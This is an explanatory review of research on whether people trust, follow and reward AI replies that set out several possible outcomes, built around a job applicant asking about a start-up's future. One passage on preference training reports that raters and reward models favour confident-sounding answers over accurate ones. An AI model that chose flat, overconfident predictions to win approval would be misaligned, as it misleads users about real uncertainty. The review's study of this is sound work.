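# Whether users trust and reward AI systems that present several live scenarios

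## What it means to present several live scenarios, and how people's responses are measured

People often ask AI systems questions that nobody can yet answer with certainty, such as how a court will rule or whether a new business will last. A system can commit to one outcome or describe several that are still possible. This choice may affect how much people trust the system, whether they act on its answer, how well they decide, and how satisfied they are afterwards. Developers also use people's ratings of answers to train later models, so a type of answer that people dislike may become less common.

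One example serves throughout. A start-up has offered a user a job, and the user asks a chatbot what will have happened to the company two years from now. On the same evidence, the chatbot could give any of these replies:

| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Flat prediction | The company will be independent and funded. |
| Hedged prediction | I'm not sure, but the company will probably be independent and funded. |
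| Prediction with a probability | There is a 60% chance that the company will be independent and funded. |
| Range | The company will have between 20 and 90 staff. |
| Three scenarios | There is a 60% chance that the company will be independent and funded, a 25% chance that a larger firm will have acquired it and a 15% chance that it will have closed. |

A live scenario is an outcome that the available evidence leaves plausible enough to matter for the decision. Acquisition and closure are both live here, since either could end the job. The flat prediction is a single-answer output because it gives one outcome and no alternatives. A hedge weakens the claim but still mentions only one outcome. The bare probability shows the user that there is a 40% chance of something else but not what it would be, although a buyout and a bankruptcy call for different preparations. The range covers many values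 of one quantity but does not show the gaps between distinct outcomes, such as closure, which would leave the company with no staff. Only the last reply is a multi-scenario output, one that sets out two or more live scenarios, with or without probabilities. Few experiments test that exact form. Most of the evidence concerns related forms, such as ranges from human forecasters or conflicting answers from several chatbots.

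### Three reasons for giving several answers

An adviser might decline to name a single outcome for a company because its future is still open. If the founders have not decided whether to sell, no document records what they will do. Or the adviser may not have seen information that exists, such as accounts showing how long the company's cash will last. The question may also be ambiguous, since "what will have happened to the company" could refer to the legal entity, the product or the team, and an acquisition might preserve one and end another.

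Statisticians call uncertainty about a still-open outcome aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a fair coin. No further context or training data would let a model do better than 50% on the next flip, whereas more information does reduce epistemic uncertainty. The start-up forecast involves both kinds, because seeing the accounts would improve it but some uncertainty would remain.

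The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the coin suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that it blurs once a system can converse. An apparent gap in knowledge turns out to be irreducible if further searching does not help, and an ambiguous question becomes answerable once the user clarifies it. The formal definitions also conflict. An adviser might be sure that the start-up is already bound to succeed or bound to fail, but have no idea which. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined by how strongly the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if it is defined by how many remain. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend that a chatbot explain why it is uncertain, what the options are and what further information would help. That explanation is more useful to the job applicant than a correct label for the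 uncertainty.

A single confidence score cannot distinguish missing knowledge from other sources of uncertainty. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several right answers and one too vague to answer. They applied 16 methods of estimating uncertainty to five language models. Every method became worse at picking out bad answers when missing knowledge was no longer the only source of uncertainty. The method that relies on the model's own stated confidence lost the most on questions with several right answers, falling from 0.61 to 0.26 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. These questions are only loosely similar to the start-up question, because "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two correct replies, while the start-up will have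 only one outcome.

Setting out several outcomes also differs from setting out several values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent choosing between a promotion and more time with the children. Two advisers recommend family time, one because being present matters and the other because refusing now keeps the parent free for a bigger offer later. A third recommends the promotion because money is also a way to care for a family. No later event will show which adviser was right, whereas one of the start-up scenarios will come true, and anyone can then check how much probability the chatbot gave it. Keeping several possible outcomes in view is called outcome pluralism, and it is a separate aim from Overton pluralism, which means covering the reasonable opinions on a question. A real job decision requires thinking about both outcomes and values,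 because a 15% chance of closure matters more to an applicant with a mortgage than to one with savings.

### Trust, reliance and the quality of decisions

Trust is a person's attitude to an adviser. Researchers usually measure it with ratings, either a direct question ("Do you trust ChatGPT?") or a scale of several items. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things the word often covers: a judgement that a system deserves trust, a willingness to depend on it and the act of depending on it. They acknowledge that questionnaires rarely separate the judgement from the willingness, since many scales also include questions about whether the system is reliable.

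Reliance is how far a person acts on advice. Experimenters measure it with a design called the judge-advisor system, in which a participant makes a first estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used this design with AI advice. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and predicted and rated again. Without the first estimate, experimenters could not tell whether the advice changed a participant's mind or matched what the participant already thought.

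For numerical estimates the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the applicant first guesses that the start-up will have 40 staff in two years. The chatbot suggests 60, and the applicant settles on 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the applicant ignored the advice, and 1 means that the applicant adopted it fully. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. The average of two independent, well-meant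 estimates is usually more accurate than a single one, so a weight near 0.5 is a sensible benchmark, though most people keep more of their own first guess.

The formula has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, and its result falls outside the 0-to-1 scale when someone overshoots the advice or moves away from it. Researchers commonly drop the undefined cases and set the others to 0 or 1; in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* these were 0.67% and 2.67% of observations, respectively. Other choices matter more. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), advice from a personal AI system had a weight of 0.41 by this formula, excluding cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast. A statistical fit pooled across rounds with a single adviser gave 0.55. Small differences between experiments may therefore reflect how the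 weight was calculated.

When people choose between options, researchers count agreements and switches. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formulas. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the advice. The switch fraction is the better guide to reliance, because an applicant who always expected the start-up to survive will agree with the flat prediction without having relied on it.

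None of this shows whether following the advice was wise. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong; overreliance means following advice that is wrong. Researchers commonly measure appropriate reliance with two ratios. Suppose a participant starts out wrong on ten questions where the advice is right, and switches to the advice on seven. Their relative AI reliance is 0.7. On ten other questions, the participant starts out right and the advice is wrong. They keep their answer on four, so their relative self-reliance is 0.4. This participant benefits from good advice but is often misled by bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found these ratios in about half. Many of the others looked only at final answers, which don't distinguish someone who spotted an error from someone who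 never needed the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, often on tasks they had no personal stake in, so the findings may not apply well to someone choosing a job.

All these measures are harder to apply when a reply presents several scenarios. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that if a chatbot argues for both of two options and recommends neither, it is unclear what following it would mean. If the applicant reads the three scenarios and takes the job, that choice alone does not show whether the applicant relied on them. An experimenter could instead record the applicant's estimate of the chance of survival before and after the reply. An applicant who moves from 90% to 75% after reading a reply that gives 60% has moved halfway to the reply's figure, which is a weight of 0.5. This measure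 would still miss other effects of the scenarios, such as an applicant asking what happens to staff shares in a buyout before taking the job as planned.

Satisfaction is how content a person is with the reply or the exchange, and researchers measure it with ratings or by letting people choose between replies. Decision quality is how good the resulting decision is. Where a correct answer exists, researchers can measure decision quality by accuracy, as 16 of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. Where there is no correct answer to check against, Ibrahim and colleagues propose checking whether people reached their goals, if necessary days or weeks later. A single outcome is weak evidence of decision quality, because joining the start-up can be a sensible decision even if the company later closes.

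Forecasts need a test over many cases for the same reason. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a chatbot gives each of 100 start-ups a 60% chance of remaining independent and funded, about 60 of them should do so. Across many forecasts like the three-scenario reply, the outcomes given 25% and 15% should also occur about that often. A flat prediction has no probability to check, and the "probably" in a hedge might mean 55% or 90%. Good calibration is not enough, because a chatbot that quoted the average rates for all start-ups could be perfectly calibrated and tell the applicant nothing about this one.

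### When ratings and behaviour part

Trust ratings are easy to collect, but they do not always predict whether people rely on a system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave 123 students 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. For 37 students, the assistant argued for the wrong answer four times in a row. On the fifth question it argued against the student's own first answer, and 61% of these students adopted its position. In a closing questionnaire, the same group rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. They averaged 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among students whose assistant had been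 right on the first four questions.

The gap is real, but 61% overstates it. Each student felt unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The researchers also made the advice on that question correct for half of the participants, so following it was not always a mistake. Finally, the students gave their ratings after seeing the fifth answer, and their opinion may have dropped further by then.

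Later experiments in the series removed some of these doubts. When 128 other students received no feedback, the assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded them on the fifth question 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the one that had been right four times. A third experiment, with 420 students, ended on the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The always-wrong assistant talked 48% of students out of their correct answer without feedback and 21% with feedback, the latter not reliably above chance. A hint from an equally bad source, with no conversation, persuaded 16% without feedback and 6% with it. In the last experiment, online participants sided with an AI adviser in 83% of conversations and with a human one in 65%. A perfect record also helped the AI adviser far more than the human advisers. On the final question, the AI persuaded 90%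 of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for the humans.

People relied heavily on the AI assistants at first, and relied on them less mainly after seeing proof of error. The job applicant won't have such proof for two years. Every adviser in these experiments argued for a single answer, so the experiments don't show whether several scenarios would have made the students more careful.

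The opposite gap also occurs. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy than the human one, by 0.92 standard deviations. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. Greater trust may have had little effect because the AI system and the humans, when they named a sum, suggested almost the same one, about £36. In forecasting, too, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's preference for one source did not predict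 whether or how they used its advice.

The distinction matters for AI systems because of preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. In the common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The comparisons measure something close to satisfaction at the moment of reading. They do not record whether anyone relied on the answer, and for an open question they cannot record how the decision turned out. Drawing on earlier experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues report that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and that reward models tend to favour certainty over accuracy. Raters with that preference would choose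 the flat prediction over the three scenarios, and the chatbot would be trained on their choice long before anyone knew what happened to the start-up.

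## How people judge advisers who give ranges and probabilities

The preference for confident answers predates chatbots. Psychologists documented it with human advisers, and in some experiments people favoured advisers who expressed certainty without grounds for it. In other experiments, people trusted advice just as much, or followed it slightly more, when it came with a range or a probability. The results differ partly because advisers can express uncertainty in very different ways, and the way it is expressed might also affect how a user receives the three-scenario reply about the start-up.

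### When certainty pays

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought they were and, in the third experiment, how many stocks the students thought they had called correctly. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Stone said in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) that people apply it "even when that is not the case".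 Since both advisers gave probabilities, the students were showing a preference for more extreme probabilities rather than a dislike of probabilities in general. On the start-up question, they might have preferred a 95% chance of survival to a 60% chance.

Overconfidence also helped advisers sell their advice in the experiments reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011). Competition made the advisers more overconfident, even when the advisers differed in quality.

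This advantage shrinks when people can see who was right. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked people to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser then named a ten-pound band and said how likely it was to contain the true weight. Confident advisers claimed about 95% confidence and unsure advisers about 30%. The experimenters made each adviser either right or wrong on five photographs in a row. In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. Among accurate advisers, participants rated the confident ones as more credible than the unsure ones (4.00 to 3.67). Among inaccurate advisers, they rated the unsure ones as more credible (2.84 to 2.23).

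A second experiment, with 377 participants, varied access to feedback. Some participants learned how accurate the adviser had been, some never did, and some could find out by giving up a ticket in a prize lottery. The average weight of advice was:

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For the price of a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
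| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference with free feedback could easily be due to chance, but the other two were statistically significant. Having a confident adviser also made people less likely to check. When feedback cost a ticket, 35% of people with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of people with an unsure one.

It was partly reasonable for participants to be influenced by the confident advisers, since someone with no other information should give more weight to a claim made with 95% confidence than to one made with 30%. But the experimenters had set confidence independently of accuracy, so participants could not use it to judge which advisers to believe. An applicant who rates a chatbot's forecast on the evening it arrives, before the outcome is known, is in the same position as the participants who received no feedback.

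Overconfidence does not always damage an adviser's reputation, even after feedback arrives. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked participants to compare a confident person with a cautious one, as possible collaborators or advisers, then revealed how well each had performed. At first participants favoured the confident person. After learning of a poor performance, they thought less of someone who had expressed confidence in words than of the cautious person. They still favoured someone who had shown confidence only through manner, unless that manner was clearly tied to a claim that could prove false. A flat prediction about the start-up is such a claim, so it is easier to hold against a chatbot later than a generally assured tone.

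### An unsure adviser and uncertain advice

An adviser can sound sure while giving uncertain advice, as a weather forecaster does when announcing a 60% chance of rain. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the adviser's confidence from the uncertainty of the advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or, in two studies, chose between two advisers.

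Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of the wording. Some advisers first said they were not sure. Separately, the advice could be a flat prediction that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game, a 57% chance that they would win, or a statement that they were more likely to win. One basketball prediction was that two teams would score between 197 and 217 points. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

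Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were not sure, but not to advice that gave ranges or probabilities or said one result was more likely. They sometimes rated such advice above flat predictions. When they had to choose between advisers, most chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

The one exception was that participants disliked it when an adviser who otherwise sounded confident added "probably". The hedged reply about the start-up, "I'm not sure, but the company will probably be independent and funded", contains both phrases that participants disliked in these experiments. The reply that gives a 60% chance uses neither phrase, although it expresses at least as much doubt.

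It is unclear why "probably" does worse than "more likely", but it may sound like a retreat from a claim, whereas "more likely" is the claim itself. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator?* describes seven studies in which hedges worked better if they implied a higher likelihood ("likely" rather than "might") or were offered as a personal view ("in my opinion") rather than in general terms ("probably"). Both kinds of hedge made the speaker seem more confident. Speakers can evidently refer to their own judgement without losing influence, so "I am not sure" probably does damage because it admits uncertainty, not because it uses the word "I".

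### Following advice that comes with a range

In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons tested whether people also act on uncertain advice. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn bonuses for accurate predictions. Ten studies were about sports games, one was about US deaths from COVID-19 by a later date, and one was about the preferences of people in an earlier survey.

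Participants made a prediction and then saw an adviser's best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Some participants also saw a confidence interval around the same guess, such as a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the adviser's.

People followed advice slightly more when it came with an interval in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. In the sports studies, the increase was typically about three percentage points. In the largest study, with 3,842 participants, the share of choices that matched the adviser's number rose from 30.4% to 33.1%. The share rose more in the survey study, from 34.8% without an interval to 40.6% with a 75% interval and 40.8% with a 95% interval. In the COVID-19 study,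 the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.52.

The one study that went the other way asked how many hits two baseball teams would make. The share fell from 50.6% to 49.6%, a difference well within chance. Participants had no information about how many hits are normal, and 14% made very extreme predictions. Many may have relied on the adviser whether or not the advice included an interval, because they had so little idea of the answer.

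The gains are small, but they are evidence against the common fear that advisers lose influence when they give a range. A statistical model gave the advice in ten of the twelve studies, and people may expect ranges from a model and not think less of it for giving them. That cannot fully explain the results, because both studies with a human adviser also found significant gains.

One of Gaertig and Simmons's two explanations is that people find advice more credible when it acknowledges uncertainty about the outcome. In the survey study, participants rated the same best guess as more accurate when it came with an interval, while their opinion of their own guess did not change. They followed the advice equally often with the wide and the narrow interval, so the acknowledgement may have mattered more than the amount of uncertainty.

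The other explanation is that an interval shows people when their own guess is implausible. An applicant who expected the start-up to have 200 staff would have more reason to reconsider after reading "between 20 and 90" than "about 50". In eight of the 11 studies where the researchers could examine this, participants whose first guess fell outside the interval followed the advice significantly more when they saw the interval. The effect was weaker for guesses inside the interval and sometimes reversed. In the COVID-19 study, participants whose first guess was inside the interval gave the advice a weight of 0.43 without seeing the interval and 0.37 after seeing it. The evidence for both explanations comes from exploratory analyses, so it is less secure than the main result.

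Following advice more closely helps only if the advice is good. In one of the baseball studies, a human adviser's numbers were random and participants' own guesses were more accurate. Adding an interval still raised the share of choices that went to the adviser from 31.1% to 35.4%. In another study, the effect of the interval did not depend on whether the advice was good or random. A range can therefore make a poor forecast more persuasive and so increase overreliance.

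### Trust in scientific and official estimates

People may expect experts to be more certain about how many people are unemployed than about a football score. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested how stating the uncertainty in such figures affects trust. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

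Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the sentence made a statistically significant difference. It also slightly reduced trust in the report's writers, while the range did not. In a second experiment, the sentence again lowered trust in the number but had no significant effect on trust in the source. The full project had 5,780 participants and included a test on the BBC News website. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, the best results came from labelling a figure as an estimate and giving its range.

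Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment during the pandemic, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% may have slightly reduced trust in the figure but did not affect trust in the people who produced it. Saying only that the figure was uncertain, without giving a range, could reduce both.

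Studies differ on whether ranges raise or lower trust. Gaertig and Simmons cite work by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people trusted scientists' climate projections more when the estimates came with a 90% interval. But Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number.

Averages can also hide disagreement between readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews early research on how people reacted when the government gave ranges for environmental health risks. In one study, about a third of participants thought discussing a range made the government seem less competent. A later analysis of several studies found that 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and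 incompetence. Education may matter too. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and reduced their trust, while more-educated women accepted it more readily. A chatbot that gives everyone the same three scenarios could therefore please most users but lose the trust of some.

### Do people punish ignorance and accept an open future?

These findings may fit together because people punish an adviser's own ignorance ("I am not sure") but accept uncertainty in the world, such as "a 57% chance" in a game. If so, users should accept several scenarios for the start-up as long as they see that its future is still open.

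In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) gave UK participants an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. They told some participants that the evidence behind the estimate was of high, low or uncertain quality. Across three experiments with 6,489 participants, people trusted the estimate less and used it less in their decisions when the evidence was labelled low or uncertain quality than when its quality was not mentioned. A high-quality label made no significant difference. These results give some support to the idea that people react badly to an admission of limited knowledge, although trusting weak evidence less is also sensible.

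Other results fit poorly. The number of unemployed people in a past quarter is already settled, so a range around it reflects limited knowledge, not an open future. Readers still trusted the figure almost as much with the range as without it. The sentence that did lower their trust attributed the uncertainty to the estimate, without mentioning any failing by the statisticians. Kerr and colleagues compared the two situations in a second experiment by showing 2,309 people estimates of either current or future COVID-19 deaths. Ranges had little effect on trust in the estimates of future deaths, much as they had for present figures.

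In five experiments for a doctoral thesis, *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, Woo (2025) found that participants paid limited attention to whether an adviser's wording suited the type of uncertainty they faced. A chatbot may therefore gain little from making clear whether its uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or from an outcome that is still undecided, even though that distinction would help a user decide whether to look for more information.

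Most of the findings fit a simpler explanation, that people dislike expressions of doubt that give them no useful information. "I am not sure" and "it could be somewhat higher or lower" weaken a claim without showing by how much. A range shows how far off the estimate might be, and "more likely" at least compares the possible results. But this explanation does not account for the penalty for "probably", which is about as informative as "more likely".

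It also does not explain why the unsure advisers in the weight-guessing experiments had less influence, since they gave exact probabilities. This may be because of how they framed their uncertainty. They gave a probability of about 30% for a band only ten pounds wide, whereas the intervals in the 2023 studies had probabilities of 75% or more. The same belief can often be stated either way: an adviser who is 30% sure that someone weighs between 150 and 159 pounds might be 90% sure that the person weighs between 130 and 180. People may follow the second statement more readily because its probability is higher. For the start-up, "a 60% chance of staying independent" might then seem weaker than "an 85% chance of either staying independent or being acquired", although both are consistent with the three-scenario forecast. An experiment could test this by keeping the adviser's belief fixed and changing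 only how it is stated.

### From a range to a list of scenarios

The baseball probabilities come closest to a multi-scenario output. A game has two possible winners, so a reader who sees that the Cubs have a 57% chance of winning also learns that their opponents have a 43% chance. Participants did not rate advisers lower for giving these probabilities, which is encouraging for replies with two scenarios. It is weaker evidence for replies with three or more, where the user has more to take in and the most likely outcome may have a probability below 50%.

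A range around a best guess is less similar to a multi-scenario reply. In the 2023 studies, every participant saw one central number and could adopt it without thinking about the interval. The outcomes inside the interval differed only by degree, unlike the three scenarios for the start-up. A multi-scenario reply may also describe each outcome as a short story, which can affect forecasts in other ways.

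If intervals make people follow advice more because they acknowledge uncertainty, a list of scenarios should have a similar effect. The effect may be weaker if intervals work by showing people that their own guess is implausible. An applicant who expects the company to survive, for example, will find survival among the three scenarios and may see no reason to reconsider. However, in three further experiments, Woo found that participants often became less confident when an adviser agreed with them but sounded unsure, even though the evidence was clear. This happened most consistently when participants were far more confident than an expert adviser.

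The source of the alternatives may also matter. One adviser could say that the start-up will have between 20 and 90 staff, or two advisers could disagree, one saying 20 and the other 90. The extremes are the same, but in the second case the applicant also has to decide whom to believe. Psychologists including Smithson, Benjamin and Budescu have studied conflict between sources separately from vagueness. Conflict aversion is a preference for imprecise sources that agree over precise sources that contradict each other.

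Schneider and colleagues cite earlier findings that disagreement among experts can reduce trust and affect decisions. In their own experiments, some participants read that the evidence was low quality because experts disagreed, and others read that it was low quality because data were lacking. Giving a reason did not change the effect of the quality label, so disagreement did not add a clear penalty. But participants only read that experts disagreed, rather than seeing two experts' conflicting answers and having to choose between them.

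The three-scenario reply avoids that choice because one source gives the alternatives and the probability of each. An applicant who got a different flat prediction from each of three chatbots would see the same possible outcomes but would have to estimate their probabilities alone.

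## What best-case and worst-case scenarios do to forecasts and decisions

Long before chatbots existed, companies and governments used scenario planning, which means guiding decisions with several stories about the future. Its advocates argue that the stories make people consider a wider range of outcomes. If so, the three-scenario reply about the start-up should leave the applicant less certain that the company will survive and better prepared for a buyout or a closure. The evidence is mixed, and in one experiment, people who read a best-case and a worst-case story made less accurate forecasts than people who read neither.

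### The claim behind scenario planning

Government agencies in the United States and France began using scenarios in the 1950s for policies that would last for decades. Royal Dutch Shell adopted the method in the late 1960s, and other firms took notice when Shell coped well with the jump in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), who recount this history in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement, all with students.

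*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version of the method. Planners list the forces that could affect a question, group the related ones, and work out two extreme but plausible outcomes for each group. They then select the two most uncertain and important groups. Combining the two groups' outcomes gives four futures, and the planners write a story about each. For the start-up, the two groups might be demand for its product and investors' willingness to fund it. The planners avoid probabilities, which they think tie people too closely to past events. The three-scenario reply does give probabilities, so it combines scenarios with a forecast.

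Two early experiments had conflicting results on whether scenarios make people less certain. The researchers asked participants for ranges they were 90% sure contained the true value, and took wider ranges to mean greater uncertainty. In 1993, Schoemaker found that MBA students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of figures such as Chicago's murder rate. Phadnis and colleagues note that only the 1996 experiment had a control group, and that the MBA students knew more about what they were forecasting.

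*People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) notes that in early research, confidence fell when people wrote the alternative scenarios themselves and rose when researchers supplied them. A chatbot also supplies the scenarios, so its users may be more like the second group.

The wording of the request also affects how wide a range people give. Derbyshire and colleagues showed 264 people diagrams of the forces affecting UK house prices and COVID-19 deaths. They gave the current figure for each and asked for a high and a low future value that would be "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". Depending on the complexity of the diagram, the average gap between the high and low house prices was £66,000 to £85,000 for probable values, £83,000 to £100,000 for plausible values and £174,000 to £213,000 for surprising ones. For COVID-19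 deaths, the plausible range was not reliably wider than the probable one, but the surprising range was wider than both. Asking for plausible extremes may therefore broaden people's thinking less than scenario planners hope. Asking for surprising values produced wider ranges, although people may have named extreme values to fit the word "surprising", without believing that such values could occur.

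### An experiment with six products

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested how people combine scenarios with data. They gave 68 business students at Bilkent University charts showing the previous 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets. For each product, students forecast the next week's demand, estimated the probability that actual demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to produce.

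The researchers had created the data with a simple formula:

demand in a given week = 125 + random error

The random error had a standard deviation of 12.5 units for three products and 25 for the other three. There was no trend, so the best forecast was always 125 units, even if demand had just jumped or dropped.

One group saw only the charts. The second group also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic story about each product, and the third read a strongly worded pair. For one phone, called Product K, the optimistic story mentioned good reviews and an attractive price, while the pessimistic story described a dispute with the supplier of a key part. The results were:

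| Group | Students | Average forecast error | Average chance of having enough stock | Expected total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 23 | 16.88 units | 44.9% | 665.2 units |
| Mild pair | 23 | 24.27 units | 42.2% | 628.4 units |
| Strong pair | 22 | 23.37 units | 42.6% | 642.9 units |

The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a forecast and 125, was about 40% larger in the groups that read scenarios. The difference between the mild and strong pairs was not statistically significant. Commercial forecasting software, using the same 20 weeks of data, had an error of only 10.67 units.

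The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. A student who forecasts 140 units and is 80% sure that demand will fall between 133 and 147 implicitly assumes a standard deviation of about 5.5 units, far below the true 12.5 or 25. The researchers calculated the implied standard deviation for all 408 forecasts, and it was too low in 402 of them. The three groups did not differ significantly. Students also failed to allow for more variation in the noisier products, even though they could see it in the charts.

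### How opposite stories can amplify noise

When people extend a chart by eye, they tend to give too much weight to the last data point. Goodwin and colleagues think the optimistic and pessimistic stories made this worse. Suppose demand drops by chance in the final week. The pessimistic story seems to fit, because a supplier dispute could explain the drop. The optimistic story doesn't fit, so the reader discounts it, treats the random drop as the start of a decline and makes a lower forecast. After a random rise, the optimistic story leads to a higher forecast. *Why/when can scenarios be harmful for judgmental demand forecasts* (Gönül, Goodwin and Önkal, 2020) describes the matching story as a justification for reading more into the latest movement.

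A statistical analysis of the forecasts supports part of this account. For the less noisy products, each unit of difference between the last observation and the product's average moved forecasts in the same direction by about 1.06 units without scenarios and about 1.52 units with them. Product K, for example, averaged about 122 units a week but sold 99 in its last week. The estimates imply that students who saw only the chart would forecast about 99, the same as that week, while those who also read both scenarios would forecast a further fall, to about 92.

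The researchers inferred from the forecasts that students ignored the conflicting story, but the analysis does not show that they did. Both stories may instead have convinced students that demand could really change. It would then be reasonable for students to give the latest observation more weight, since it would seem more informative than older ones.

The design may also exaggerate the harm that scenarios do in practice. The stories had no connection to the data, so any change they caused in a forecast was likely to be an error. A forecaster who ignored a real supplier dispute might do badly. For the start-up, the risk is greatest if the scenarios add vivid detail but little evidence. An applicant who has just read that the company won a large customer might then focus on the survival scenario and overlook the other two. The chatbot's probabilities could limit this by showing how much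 weight each scenario deserves, but the experiment did not test that because the students received no probabilities.

### The effect on production decisions

The students could make at most 750 units across the six products. Making 125 of each would give the highest expected sales, 695.8 units. Making 150 units of five products and none of one noisy product would give the highest average chance of having enough stock, 76.9%. Since the students did not know which goal mattered more, the researchers judged their plans on both.

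The researchers counted one plan as beating another if it was at least as good on both measures and better on one. On average, a plan made without scenarios beat 12.6 of the 23 plans in the mild group and 11.4 of the 22 in the strong group. A plan from either scenario group beat fewer than four of the 23 plans made without scenarios.

The less accurate forecasts seem to explain the difference. The researchers replaced each student's forecast with the software's, kept the amount the student had added or subtracted when choosing production, and adjusted the totals to 750 units. The groups' results then no longer differed significantly. But between 65% and 74% of students in each group also failed to use all the available capacity, so scenarios were not the only problem.

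Students still found the scenarios useful for making forecasts, rating them 4.38 in the mild group and 4.25 in the strong group on a scale from 1 to 5. A developer who relied on such ratings would conclude that the scenarios had helped.
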